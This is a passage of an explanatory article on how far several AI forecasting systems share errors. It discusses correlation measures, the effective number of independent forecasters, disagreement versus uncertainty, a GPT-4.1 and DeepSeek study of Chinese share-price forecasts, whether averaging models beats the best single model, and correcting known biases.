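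This correction does not account for question difficulty either. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

But the same adjustment can hide shared mistakes, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, since the method attributed every shared failure to the question being hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. In the Hugging Face data, the models also formed two groups that matched who had built them rather than how accurate they were, which is better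 evidence that related models share errors.

If three AI systems all miss a question, asking all three does not help the user, whether the question was hard or the systems learned the same falsehood. The cause does matter for predicting whether they will also be wrong together on other questions. If they missed a quiz question because it was hard, that is little evidence about their forecasts of next year's inflation, but a habit learned from shared training could affect both.

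### The correlation of 0.77 between three companies' forecasts

Spiro measured shared error on real forecasts, using the 568 Metaculus questions described earlier. The correlation between signed errors averaged 0.77, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

A high correlation would appear even if the models had no shared bias, because both errors subtract the same outcome. Suppose every event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters are right on average but have independent scatter with a standard deviation of 0.15. The signed error of each is:

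forecast − outcome = (forecast − 0.3) + (0.3 − outcome)

The first part is the forecaster's own scatter, with a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The second is luck, which is identical for both. If the event happens, both forecasts turn out far too low, and if it does not, both are usually too high. The variance of an outcome with a 30% chance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total:

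0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0225) = 0.21 / 0.2325 = 0.90

Two unbiased forecasters with independent scatter therefore have a higher correlation than the 0.77 between Spiro's models, so that figure does not prove that the models share a bias. Better forecasters look even less independent. With scatter of 0.05 instead of 0.15, their correlation is 0.21 / 0.2125, or 0.99.

The correlation between AI systems also can't show whether they are less independent than people. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from a 2014 paper. But those forecasters answered different questions, and the correlation depends heavily on how much luck the questions involve and how much the forecasters disagree. A fair comparison would use the correlation between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions.

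Models built by human teams can also have highly correlated errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases that separate teams sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The errors of different teams' models had an average correlation of about 0.60. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute this to similar methods and data, but the errors are also measured against the same outcome, so an unexpected surge would raise the correlation by making all the forecasts too low together.

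### Removing the luck

A better measure compares each system with a strong benchmark forecast, such as a market price or the combined forecast of many skilled people. If the benchmark is 30% and two systems answer 45% and 42%, they deviate by +15 and +12 percentage points. The correlation between these deviations over many questions doesn't depend on how the events happen to turn out, so it can be calculated beforehand.

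The benchmark's errors still enter both deviations, but they are much smaller than the luck in the outcomes. If the benchmark is typically 5 points from the true chance and each system's forecasts scatter independently by 15 points, the deviations correlate at 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0225) = 0.10, compared with 0.90 when we subtract the outcome instead.

Spiro did not publish this correlation, but the published figures allow a rough estimate:

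1. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus its squared bias, which averages about 0.162 for the three models.
2. Multiplying by the correlations gives an average shared variance of about 0.125.
3. Luck can account for at most 0.084 of this. That is the Brier score of the Metaculus crowd, and a forecaster who knew every true chance would be expected to do at least as well.
4. Without the luck, about 0.041 of shared variance remains out of a total of 0.078, a correlation of about 0.5.

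The three models therefore did share errors, though fewer than 0.77 suggests. Leaked outcomes distort the estimate, because luck doesn't affect a model's error on a question when the model already has the answer. Leaving out the questions that Spiro flagged as likely leaks gives about 0.6, assuming the models' average biases were similar on the remaining questions.

Some of this shared error comes from missing information rather than bias. The Metaculus crowd could follow the news, while the models were given only the title and background of each question. If news had made an event nearly certain, all three models would have given it too low a probability because they lacked that information. Systems with search might share less of this error, or more if they all found the same articles.

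An AI forecast that deviates from the benchmark is sometimes more accurate than the benchmark. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested AI forecasts against market prices. When Claude's forecast and the price differed by more than 20 points, Claude beat the market in 81% of cases where the price was close to 50%, but in only 20% of cases where it was close to 0% or 100%. A deviation is therefore better evidence of error when the market price is close to 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%.

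Alur and colleagues used another method, combining the market price with the AI forecast using the weights that best predicted the outcomes. On one set of market questions, the price was more accurate, but the AI forecast still received about a third of the weight, so it contained information that the price lacked. The same calculation with two AI systems would show whether the second contains information that the first lacks.

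Ross and colleagues measured similarity between models without using outcomes. They gave seven models 64 investment scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and kept the part of each trade that this response did not explain. They then correlated these remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

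Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests had more similar remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. Averaging over more and more models would reduce the variance of the remainders from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5.

The link with ability is less certain than the reported p-values (0.001 or lower) suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. Random variation also lowers correlations, so weak models may look more independent just because their answers are erratic, although the researchers averaged five answers per scenario to limit this. The remainders are also not necessarily errors, since two models that respond sensibly to the same analysts' views would have similar remainders too.

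Errors on questions about fixed facts don't depend on chance future events. Fortuna and Bertalanič used 529 estimation questions with known answers, most of which the models could not recall. All 15 models gave estimates that were skewed toward about a million, so small quantities came out too high and large ones too low. This shared tendency raised the correlation between models' errors, but the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed its effect. Errors in the answer key explained little of the remaining correlation. The models were fairly small, and estimating a known quantity differs from forecasting, but this result is clearer evidence of shared error than Spiro's 0.77.

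### How many independent forecasters are three systems worth?

Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of systems and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of fully independent systems whose average would vary by the same amount. It assumes that the systems are about equally accurate and that the user takes a simple average of their forecasts.

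| Correlation r | 3 systems | 10 systems | Unlimited systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | unlimited |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Spiro gives an effective number of about 1.3 for the three models. The formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as the number of models grows indefinitely.

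Neither figure measures the models' independence, because r should be the correlation between their deviations from the true chance, without the luck in how events turn out. If a third forecaster of the same kind joined the two unbiased ones in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.90 would make the three worth only 1.1 independent forecasters. But their scatter around the true chance is independent, so averaging their forecasts would cut its variance from 0.0225 to 0.0075, as expected for three independent forecasters.

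The figure of 1.1 measures how much averaging improves the expected Brier score, not how many independent forecasters the models are equivalent to. Averaging lowers the score only from 0.2325 to 0.2175, a ratio of 1.07, because most of the score comes from luck that no forecaster can remove. For Spiro's models, the rough estimate of 0.5 to 0.6 is the better value of r, and it makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 to 1.5 independent forecasters.

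Different models still provide more independent evidence than copies of one model. In Begin and colleagues' quiz, errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and at 0.40 between models from four developers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Question difficulty contributes to these correlations, but each study used the same questions for same-model and different-model pairs, so the differences are still informative.

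The effective number does not measure average bias, because correlation is unaffected by any constant amount by which a system is too high or too low. If three systems are each 12 points too high but otherwise err independently, their effective number is 3, yet averaging their forecasts leaves the 12-point bias in place, just as averaging repeated answers from one system does. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models had a positive average error and that combining them did not reduce the bias. If the biases had been independent, combining the models would have reduced it by a factor of almost four.

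### Some models differ more than others

An average correlation can hide large differences between pairs of systems. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Four were standard models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The fifth was a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions.

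The researchers compared the probabilities directly, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. The calculation doesn't use outcomes, so luck in how events turned out cannot make two models look alike. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model gave forecasts that differed more from it.

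The differences seem to have been useful, because all five models had similar accuracy. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score more than removing any other model did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable.

The researchers collected the evidence beforehand and gave every model the same material, so Grok 4's forecasts can't have differed because it found other articles. Sharing the evidence probably also made the models look more alike than the companies' own products, each of which runs its own searches.

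The evidence is limited. The researchers chose the best combination from 101 possibilities using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so some of Grok 4's advantage may be due to chance. They report no margins of error and treat the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the differences. They also work for Mantic, a forecasting company with a commercial interest in showing that a well-chosen combination beats a single standard model.

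They suggest that Grok 4 may differ because of its initial training, but they did not test this. The fine-tuned model is a clearer case, because its developers trained it for forecasting. It was built on an OpenAI model, yet its forecasts differed more from Gemini 3 Pro's than GPT-5's did. Whether two systems come from different companies is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are.

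## What does disagreement between systems reveal about which is right?

Suppose a user asks three companies' systems whether a merger will close by the end of the year, and they answer 70%, 60% and 35%. At most one answer can equal the true chance, meaning the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. The answers don't show which system is closest, but because the highest and lowest are 35 points apart, at least one of those two must be off by at least 17.5 points. Comparing answers over many questions also shows which systems tend to give higher or lower probabilities than the others.

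### The smallest possible error

The three forecasts average 55% and lie +15, +5 and −20 points from that average. Their spread is the standard deviation of these deviations:

√((15² + 5² + 20²) / 3) = √216.7 = 14.7 points

The spread is linked to the errors by an exact identity. If t is the true chance, each system's error has two parts:

forecast − t = (forecast − average) + (average − t)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Averaged over the three systems, the products cancel, because the deviations from the average add up to zero. What remains is:

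average squared error = (average − t)² + spread²

Aitchison and colleagues give the same identity for AI forecasts, with the outcome instead of the true chance. They credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 paper on neural networks. Since (average − t)² cannot be negative, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least 14.7 points, whatever the true chance is.

| True chance | Errors of the three systems | Typical error |
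|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0, −10, −35 | 21.0 |
| 55% | +15, +5, −20 | 14.7 |
| 35% | +35, +25, 0 | 24.8 |

The same forecasts fit every row, so either the first system or the third could be exactly right. Because the two are 35 points apart, at least one is wrong by 17.5 points or more.

The spread sets no corresponding maximum for the typical error. If all three systems raised their forecasts by 15 points, to 85%, 75% and 50%, the spread would still be 14.7 points. With a true chance of 55%, however, the typical error would rise from 14.7 to 21.0 points. Three systems that agree perfectly have a spread of zero, but they may all be 30 points too high.

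### Is the difference larger than chance?

A system's answer varies from run to run, so some of the spread may be chance. If repeated answers from each system have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between single answers from two systems has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The gap between 70% and 60% is then weak evidence that the systems differ. Chance is a less likely explanation for the full 35-point range, because three answers from one such system would be that far apart less than 5% of the time.

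With ten runs from each system, the standard error of the gap between their averages falls to √(10²/10 + 10²/10), or 4.5 points. A 10-point gap would then probably reflect a real difference between the systems rather than chance. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, found that when answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as this formula assumes.

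A standard deviation of ten points between runs is realistic for some systems. Yuan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.152 for one run of their GPT-5.1 system and 0.142 for the average of ten, a difference of 0.010. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so that variance must be about 0.010 / 0.9 = 0.011, which is a standard deviation of 10 to 11 points. The same calculation gives about 7 points for Alur and colleagues' system, while the GPT-5.4 system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* varied by only about 4 points.

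Contradictions within one system can also arise by chance. Averaging ten runs reduced one of Yuan and colleagues' measures of inconsistency by 76%. That measure was the squared error in the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

Each run should include a new search, because a system that answers ten times from the same articles will look steadier than it is. Steady answers can still be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that sampling one model repeatedly reproduces its errors.

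### Shared bias and each system's own lean

Once chance is ruled out, the remaining differences can be studied over many questions. Each forecast is the sum of four parts:

forecast = true chance + shared bias + the system's own lean + scatter

The shared bias is the average bias of the systems compared, so their own leans add up to zero.

Suppose systems A, B and C answer the same 100 questions, and their forecasts average 52%, 47% and 39%. The true chances are the same for all three, and most of the scatter averages out. The systems' leans, measured from the overall average of 46%, are therefore about +6, +1 and −7 points. Calculating them doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

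Comparing forecasts can't reveal the bias that all the systems share, because that bias is always added to the true chance. An average true chance of 38% with a shared bias of +8 percentage points gives the same forecasts as 60% with a shared bias of −14 points. Only outcomes or some other outside benchmark can distinguish the two cases.

| System | Average forecast | Own lean | Bias if 38 events happen | Bias if 60 events happen |
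|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | +6 | +14 | −8 |
| B | 47% | +1 | +9 | −13 |
| C | 39% | −7 | +1 | −21 |

System C has almost no bias in one case and the largest bias in the other.

Even when outcomes are known, the shared bias is harder to measure than the differences between systems. Luck in how events turn out changes all three systems' errors equally, so it cancels when we compare them. If the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, its standard error over 100 questions is only 1.5 points. The shared bias is measured against the share of events that happen, which has a standard error of up to about 5 points. With 100 questions, we could therefore clearly distinguish the 5-point gap between A and B from zero, but not a shared bias of +8 points.

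Comparing forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes removes most of this luck, but it measures bias only relative to the market, whose prices may also be biased. Asking the systems about both an event and its opposite reveals a shared yes-bias without outcomes or market prices.

The four-part formula also assumes that a system's lean is the same on every question. A system might lean low on mergers and high on elections, in which case its average lean is a poor guide to either. A system that hedges can also have an average lean of zero, because its errors in opposite directions cancel out.

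### Why the majority can be wrong

Two of the three systems forecast that the merger will probably close, and the middle forecast is 60%. Neither fact is a strong reason to trust 60% or 70% over 35%.

Suppose the first two systems rely on press coverage that supports a probability of about 65%, while the third has found an objection that a regulator filed this morning. If such objections are three and a half times as common in mergers that fail as in those that close, the probability should fall from 65% to about 35%. The outlier is right because it has information the others lack. But if the objection concerned a different merger, the outlier would be the worst of the three, even though none of the forecasts had changed.

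Systems with different information can disagree even if all are calibrated. In the game with two coin tosses, a forecaster who hears the first toss disagrees in every round with one who hears nothing, though neither is biased. Over many rounds, the better-informed forecaster has a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for the other.

A majority is stronger evidence when its members make separate mistakes. Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time about whether an event will happen, and the event is as likely as not beforehand. If their errors are independent and they split two to one, the odds are 4:1 that the majority is right, because one of its two votes cancels the dissenting vote. If the two that agree always make the same mistakes, they count as one system and the odds are even. The three models that Spiro tested fall somewhere between these extremes.

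Shared errors can also weaken a majority on other tasks with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also found that when only a few judges share a blind spot, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

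*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Identifying the best model required the answer key. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time if the questions had four options.

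*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) calls agreement "neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness" and notes that a minority may be right on questions that require specialised knowledge.

Another model may not be able to pick the right forecast either. Alur and colleagues gave a model ten forecasts from copies of their system and asked it to choose the best. Its choices had a Brier score of 0.1191, almost the same as the 0.1199 without any selection. A simple average did better, at 0.1140, and a version that searched for new evidence on the points in dispute did best, at 0.1125. The differences are small, but they suggest that new evidence is more useful than rereading the same arguments.

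### Innocent causes of disagreement

One reason systems can disagree, apart from optimism or pessimism, is that their knowledge cutoffs differ. The 15 models Douven compared had cutoffs from March 2023 to August 2025. Without search, a model whose training text ends before a merger was announced can only estimate how often mergers close in general. The stated cutoffs are not fully reliable, since Kong and colleagues cite cases where models gave specific information about later events.

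Systems with search may find different articles, as with the regulator's objection. They may also interpret the question differently. "Close by the end of the year" could refer to the calendar year or the company's financial year, and one system might count shareholder approval as closing while another counts only the payment. Both forecasts could then be accurate, but for different events.

Giving every system the same articles and the same exact definition of the event helps to identify why their forecasts differ. If the forecasts then agree, the systems probably had different information or interpreted the event differently before. If the forecasts still differ, the systems are weighing the same evidence differently.

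### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) used this approach to study a disagreement between an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1. They asked both models about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, giving only each company's name and stock symbol and telling the models not to use current online data. Each model forecast the company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after its training text ended, and wrote a short description of the business.

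The American model was more optimistic on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher, and its descriptions used more positive language. Random variation probably doesn't explain the gap, because it is an average over thousands of companies and each model gave very similar forecasts when asked again a week later (correlations above 0.95).

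Cao and colleagues call this pattern "foreign bias", in contrast to the "home bias" of human investors, who tend to favour companies in their own country. They suspected that GPT-4.1 lacked information from Chinese news. Their database of Chinese financial media had an average of 27 articles per company, while their database of US media had fewer than two. The Chinese coverage was also more negative.

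If missing news caused the gap, its size should depend on which news was missing. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were about 3 yuan above DeepSeek's for companies whose negative coverage appeared only in Chinese media, and about 0.7 yuan below for companies whose positive coverage appeared only there. The gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings when a Chinese company was also listed in the United States.

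The researchers then changed the prompt, the model or the companies:

| Test | Price gap (yuan) | Earnings gap (yuan per share) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | +2.42 | +0.40 |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 |
| Forecast for 12 months ahead | +1.85 | +0.32 |
| Web search allowed | +0.53 | +0.10 |
| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
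| 100 invented companies | −0.23 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

The most direct test added summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan on average, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap between the two models was no longer statistically significant. There was also no significant gap for the invented companies, which had Chinese-sounding names but no news coverage, so the names alone did not make GPT-4.1 more optimistic. The models also showed no significant difference on 5,844 US companies, which both models' training data probably covered well.

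Together these tests are good evidence that a difference in information caused much of the gap, but weaker evidence about which information was missing. The original prompt did not include the current share price, so each model relied on a price from its training data. An older, higher price would make a model's forecast look optimistic even if the forecast reflected no judgment about the company's future. Web search, which can supply a recent price, removed 78% of the price gap.

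Cao and colleagues also argue that the Chinese news must have been absent from GPT-4.1's training text, because adding news to the prompt that the model had already learned weakly would have closed the gap only partly. That does not follow, since detailed news in the prompt could completely outweigh a weak memory. Their results on the tone of the descriptions conflict. One table shows almost no gap after the news was added, and another implies a large gap in the opposite direction.

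None of these tests could show which model was right, because a gap of 2.42 yuan would look the same if GPT-4.1 were accurate and DeepSeek too pessimistic. The outcomes settled that question, at least for this date. The published averages allow the forecasts to be split into shared bias and own lean:

| | Share price (yuan) | Earnings per share (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's average forecast | 21.97 | 1.17 |
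| DeepSeek's average forecast | 19.55 | 0.77 |
| Actual average | 19.28 | 0.59 |
| Shared bias | +1.48 | +0.38 |
| Own lean (GPT-4.1 / DeepSeek) | +1.21 / −1.21 | +0.20 / −0.20 |

DeepSeek's average price forecast was nearly right, and GPT-4.1's was about 2.7 yuan too high. Both models were too optimistic about earnings. DeepSeek's earnings forecasts were about 30% too high on average, and GPT-4.1's were about twice the actual figure, but someone who saw only the forecasts might have thought DeepSeek was pessimistic. DeepSeek shared about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's earnings bias, so comparing the two models could not have revealed that part.

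GPT-4.1 also made larger errors than DeepSeek on individual companies, by 12.3% for prices and 67.8% for earnings. But DeepSeek's price forecasts were inaccurate too. In a conference discussion of the study, Zhang (2026) calculated that they were wrong by about 8.8 yuan on average, more than 40% of the average forecast price. DeepSeek's average bias was small because large errors in both directions mostly cancelled out.

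Zhang also recommends repeating the test on other dates and with other American and Chinese models. The test used a single date, and a movement in the whole market affects thousands of share prices at once. If Chinese shares had ended the year 14% higher, GPT-4.1's average forecast would have been right and DeepSeek's would have been about 11% too low. The finding that DeepSeek was less biased on prices therefore depends on where the market ended, although the finding that GPT-4.1 was more optimistic does not.

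The direction of the gap may differ for other models or countries. Cao and colleagues point out that it depends on whether the news missing from the training text is good or bad, which users cannot check because they cannot inspect that text.

### Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

Forecasters can agree and still be very uncertain, though users might treat a small spread as a sign that the future is fairly certain. Economists distinguish disagreement from uncertainty using surveys in which forecasters give probabilities for a range of possible values of, say, inflation. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, define uncertainty as the variance of one forecaster's own distribution and disagreement as the differences between forecasters' expectations. For example, five economists who all expect inflation of 2%, give or take 3 points, agree completely but are very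 uncertain.

*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) gives a formula for the distribution obtained by averaging all the forecasters' distributions:

total variance = average individual variance + disagreement

For a yes-or-no event, the variance of a forecast p is p × (1 − p). The three merger forecasts have variances of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.2275, which average 0.226. Adding their disagreement, measured as the squared spread (0.147² = 0.022), gives a total of 0.248. Disagreement makes up only about 9% of this total uncertainty. If all three systems had answered 55%, disagreement would be zero and the total would still be 0.248.

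Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that overall uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected variability of future shocks that affect everyone, such as a sudden rise in oil prices. If this variability stays constant, changes in disagreement track changes in uncertainty. If it rises, forecasters can become much less certain without disagreeing more. How well disagreement indicates uncertainty therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting.

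Disagreement can fall as uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a model in which this happens because everyone's information is old. Suppose a series has a persistence of 0.8, and two forecasters have seen values 10 and 4 points above its long-run average. If those values are one period old, the best forecasts are 8 and 3.2 points above average, a gap of 4.8. If they are ten periods old, the best forecasts are about 1.1 and 0.4 points above average, a gap of about 0.6, but the standard deviation of each forecaster's error has risen from 60% to 99% of the series' long-run standard deviation. AI systems without search could likewise agree because they all fall back on long-run averages.

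*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested what disagreement reveals about AI forecasts of returns on shares, currencies and other assets over roughly three months. The data came from iPulse AI, the investment platform where Ramdowar works. Seven forecasters, all versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, made 928 sets of forecasts for 232 assets. Their average forecast was wrong by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and by 21.1 points in the quarter where they disagreed most.

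The forecasters' agreement did not identify cases where they had more skill. They disagreed more about volatile assets, which are harder for anyone to predict. Predicting no change in price gave an error of 9.9 points in the group where they agreed more and 21.2 points in the group where they agreed less. The forecasters' own errors were similar partly because most of their forecasts were close to zero, and so close to a prediction of no change.

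Agreement about direction was no more useful. When at least six of the seven forecasters agreed on whether the price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when fewer agreed. But this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar used the most common direction instead of the average, because accuracy in the cases with less agreement rose to 54.3%.

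## What should someone do when several systems disagree?

The usual first step is to average the forecasts. In the earlier example, when 38 of the 100 events happened, systems A, B and C had biases of +14, +9 and +1 percentage points. Their average forecast has a bias of (14 + 9 + 1) / 3 = +8 points, which is smaller than A's, slightly smaller than B's and much larger than C's. Averaging cancels the biases particular to each system but leaves the 8 points they share. It also reduces scatter, to the extent that the systems' errors are independent.

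When systems disagree, averaging their forecasts gives a lower expected squared error than choosing one system at random. The difference equals the squared spread, by the identity that links error and spread. The average can still do worse than the best system, but this matters only if the user knows which system is best.

### Does the average beat the best system?

The evidence on combining forecasts is mixed. In a 2024 experiment that Douven describes, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 tournament questions and found no statistically significant difference from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. Those models are now obsolete, and the experiment did not compare the median with the best single model.

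Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of models to supply five forecasts per question. The best combination used two forecasts from the model with extra forecasting training and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These differences are small, and the test had only 113 questions, but the results favour mixing models over taking all five forecasts from one.

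A newer test found almost no benefit over the best model. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and later gave the same results to four models. The table shows Brier scores for the last forecast on each of the 144 questions that had resolved.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
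| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |
| Half mean, half market price | 0.189 |
| One-fifth mean, four-fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The four models' scores average 0.225, so the mean forecast beat a randomly chosen model by about 0.006 on average. That improvement equals the average squared difference between the models' forecasts and their mean, so a forecast typically differed from the mean by only 7 or 8 percentage points. Averaging helped only slightly because the models mostly agreed.

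In a third test, most combinations did worse than the best model. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had AI models and people rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise, while the fundraising was still under way. Scores were the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Combinations of the top three models, of all 20 models, and of all the models and people scored lower. Combining Gemini with the best human, who scored 0.45 alone, gave 0.67. Only combining Gemini with another strong model, GPT-5 Mini (0.71 alone), raised the score, to 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant.

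Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model is better than averaging the models' forecasts. But they identified the best model after the results were in, which a user can't do. When they repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' ranking by accuracy correlated at only about 0.54 with the first ranking. Someone who picked the winner of the first round would probably have had a good model in the second, but not necessarily the best one.

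### Why the results differ

Whether an average beats the best system depends on how much the systems differ in accuracy and how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose two unbiased systems have typical errors of 1 and k, where k is at least 1, and their errors have a correlation of r. The squared error of their average is (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4. This is less than the better system's squared error of 1 if:

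k² + 2rk < 3

| Correlation between errors | The average wins if the weaker system's typical error is larger by less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

With independent errors, even a much weaker system is worth including. With a correlation of 0.9, the two systems must be almost equally good.

These results fit the three tests reasonably well. The Kickstarter forecasters differed greatly in accuracy, so most combinations did worse than the best model alone, while the pair of nearly equal models did slightly better together. Aitchison and colleagues' five models were about equally accurate, and Grok 4's forecasts differed most usefully from the others. In Tao and colleagues' test, three of the models were nearly equal, but all four read the same articles and made some of the same mistakes. Before a September interest rate decision in Norway, for example,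 all four lowered their forecasts of a rise because of softer inflation figures, but the market price went up and the central bank raised the rate.

Douven tested whether independent errors matter more than individual accuracy. Fifteen models without search answered 94 questions that resolved after their training ended. The simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313. A logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions, scored 0.241. Models whose errors correlated less with the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), but the weights had almost no relation to the models' own accuracy (−0.08). Douven concludes that the gain came from combining different patterns of error.

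That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 is not quite statistically significant. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, achieving 0.063 of the 0.072 improvement. Douven's simplest formula, which uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities, scored 0.243, but it can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. That would also explain how the learned weights improved the score while beating the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, since a cautious forecast scores slightly worse than the average when the average is right and much better when it is badly wrong.

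Equal weights are a sensible default for someone who has three systems and no long record of their accuracy. A system with a clearly worse record should be left out, and adding a system that uses different sources helps more than adding another that reads the same ones. The choice between mean and median matters less. The median was slightly better in Tao and colleagues' test, and the mean was better in Douven's (0.313 for the mean and 0.343 for the median). For ten runs of one system, Alur and colleagues found almost no difference (0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median). An advantage of the median is that one system that misreads the question can't move it far.

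### Subtracting a known bias

A record of past forecasts and outcomes can reduce the bias that averaging leaves in place. But subtracting the whole of a system's measured bias can go too far if the record is short, because part of it is luck. The user should then subtract only part of it:

corrected forecast = forecast − w × measured bias

w = (typical bias)² / ((typical bias)² + (standard error)²)

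The typical bias is how far comparable systems usually lean in either direction. Suppose it is 8 points, and a system's measured bias is +12 points. With 100 past questions and a standard error of 4.5 points, the share of the measured bias to subtract, w, is 64 / (64 + 20.25) = 0.76, so the user subtracts about 9 points. With 25 questions and a standard error of 9 points, w is 0.44, so the user subtracts about 5 points.

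The correction can make a forecast worse if the new question differs from the old ones. In Spiro's data, the three models' average bias was +0.25 on technology questions and +0.07 on geopolitics. Someone who measured the bias on technology and subtracted it from a forecast about a peace treaty would probably make that forecast far too low. A new version of the model may also have a different bias, or none.

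The wording of a question also matters, because a correction from one type of question is safe only for questions asked the same way. Suppose a system's forecasts are 9 points too high on questions about whether projects will succeed. If the cause is yes-bias, its forecasts will also be 9 points too high when the user asks whether a project will fail, but if the cause is optimism, they will be 9 points too low.

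Subtracting points also breaks down near 0% and 100%. Taking 9 points from a forecast of 4% gives −5%. Murphy avoids this by working in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b + source offset

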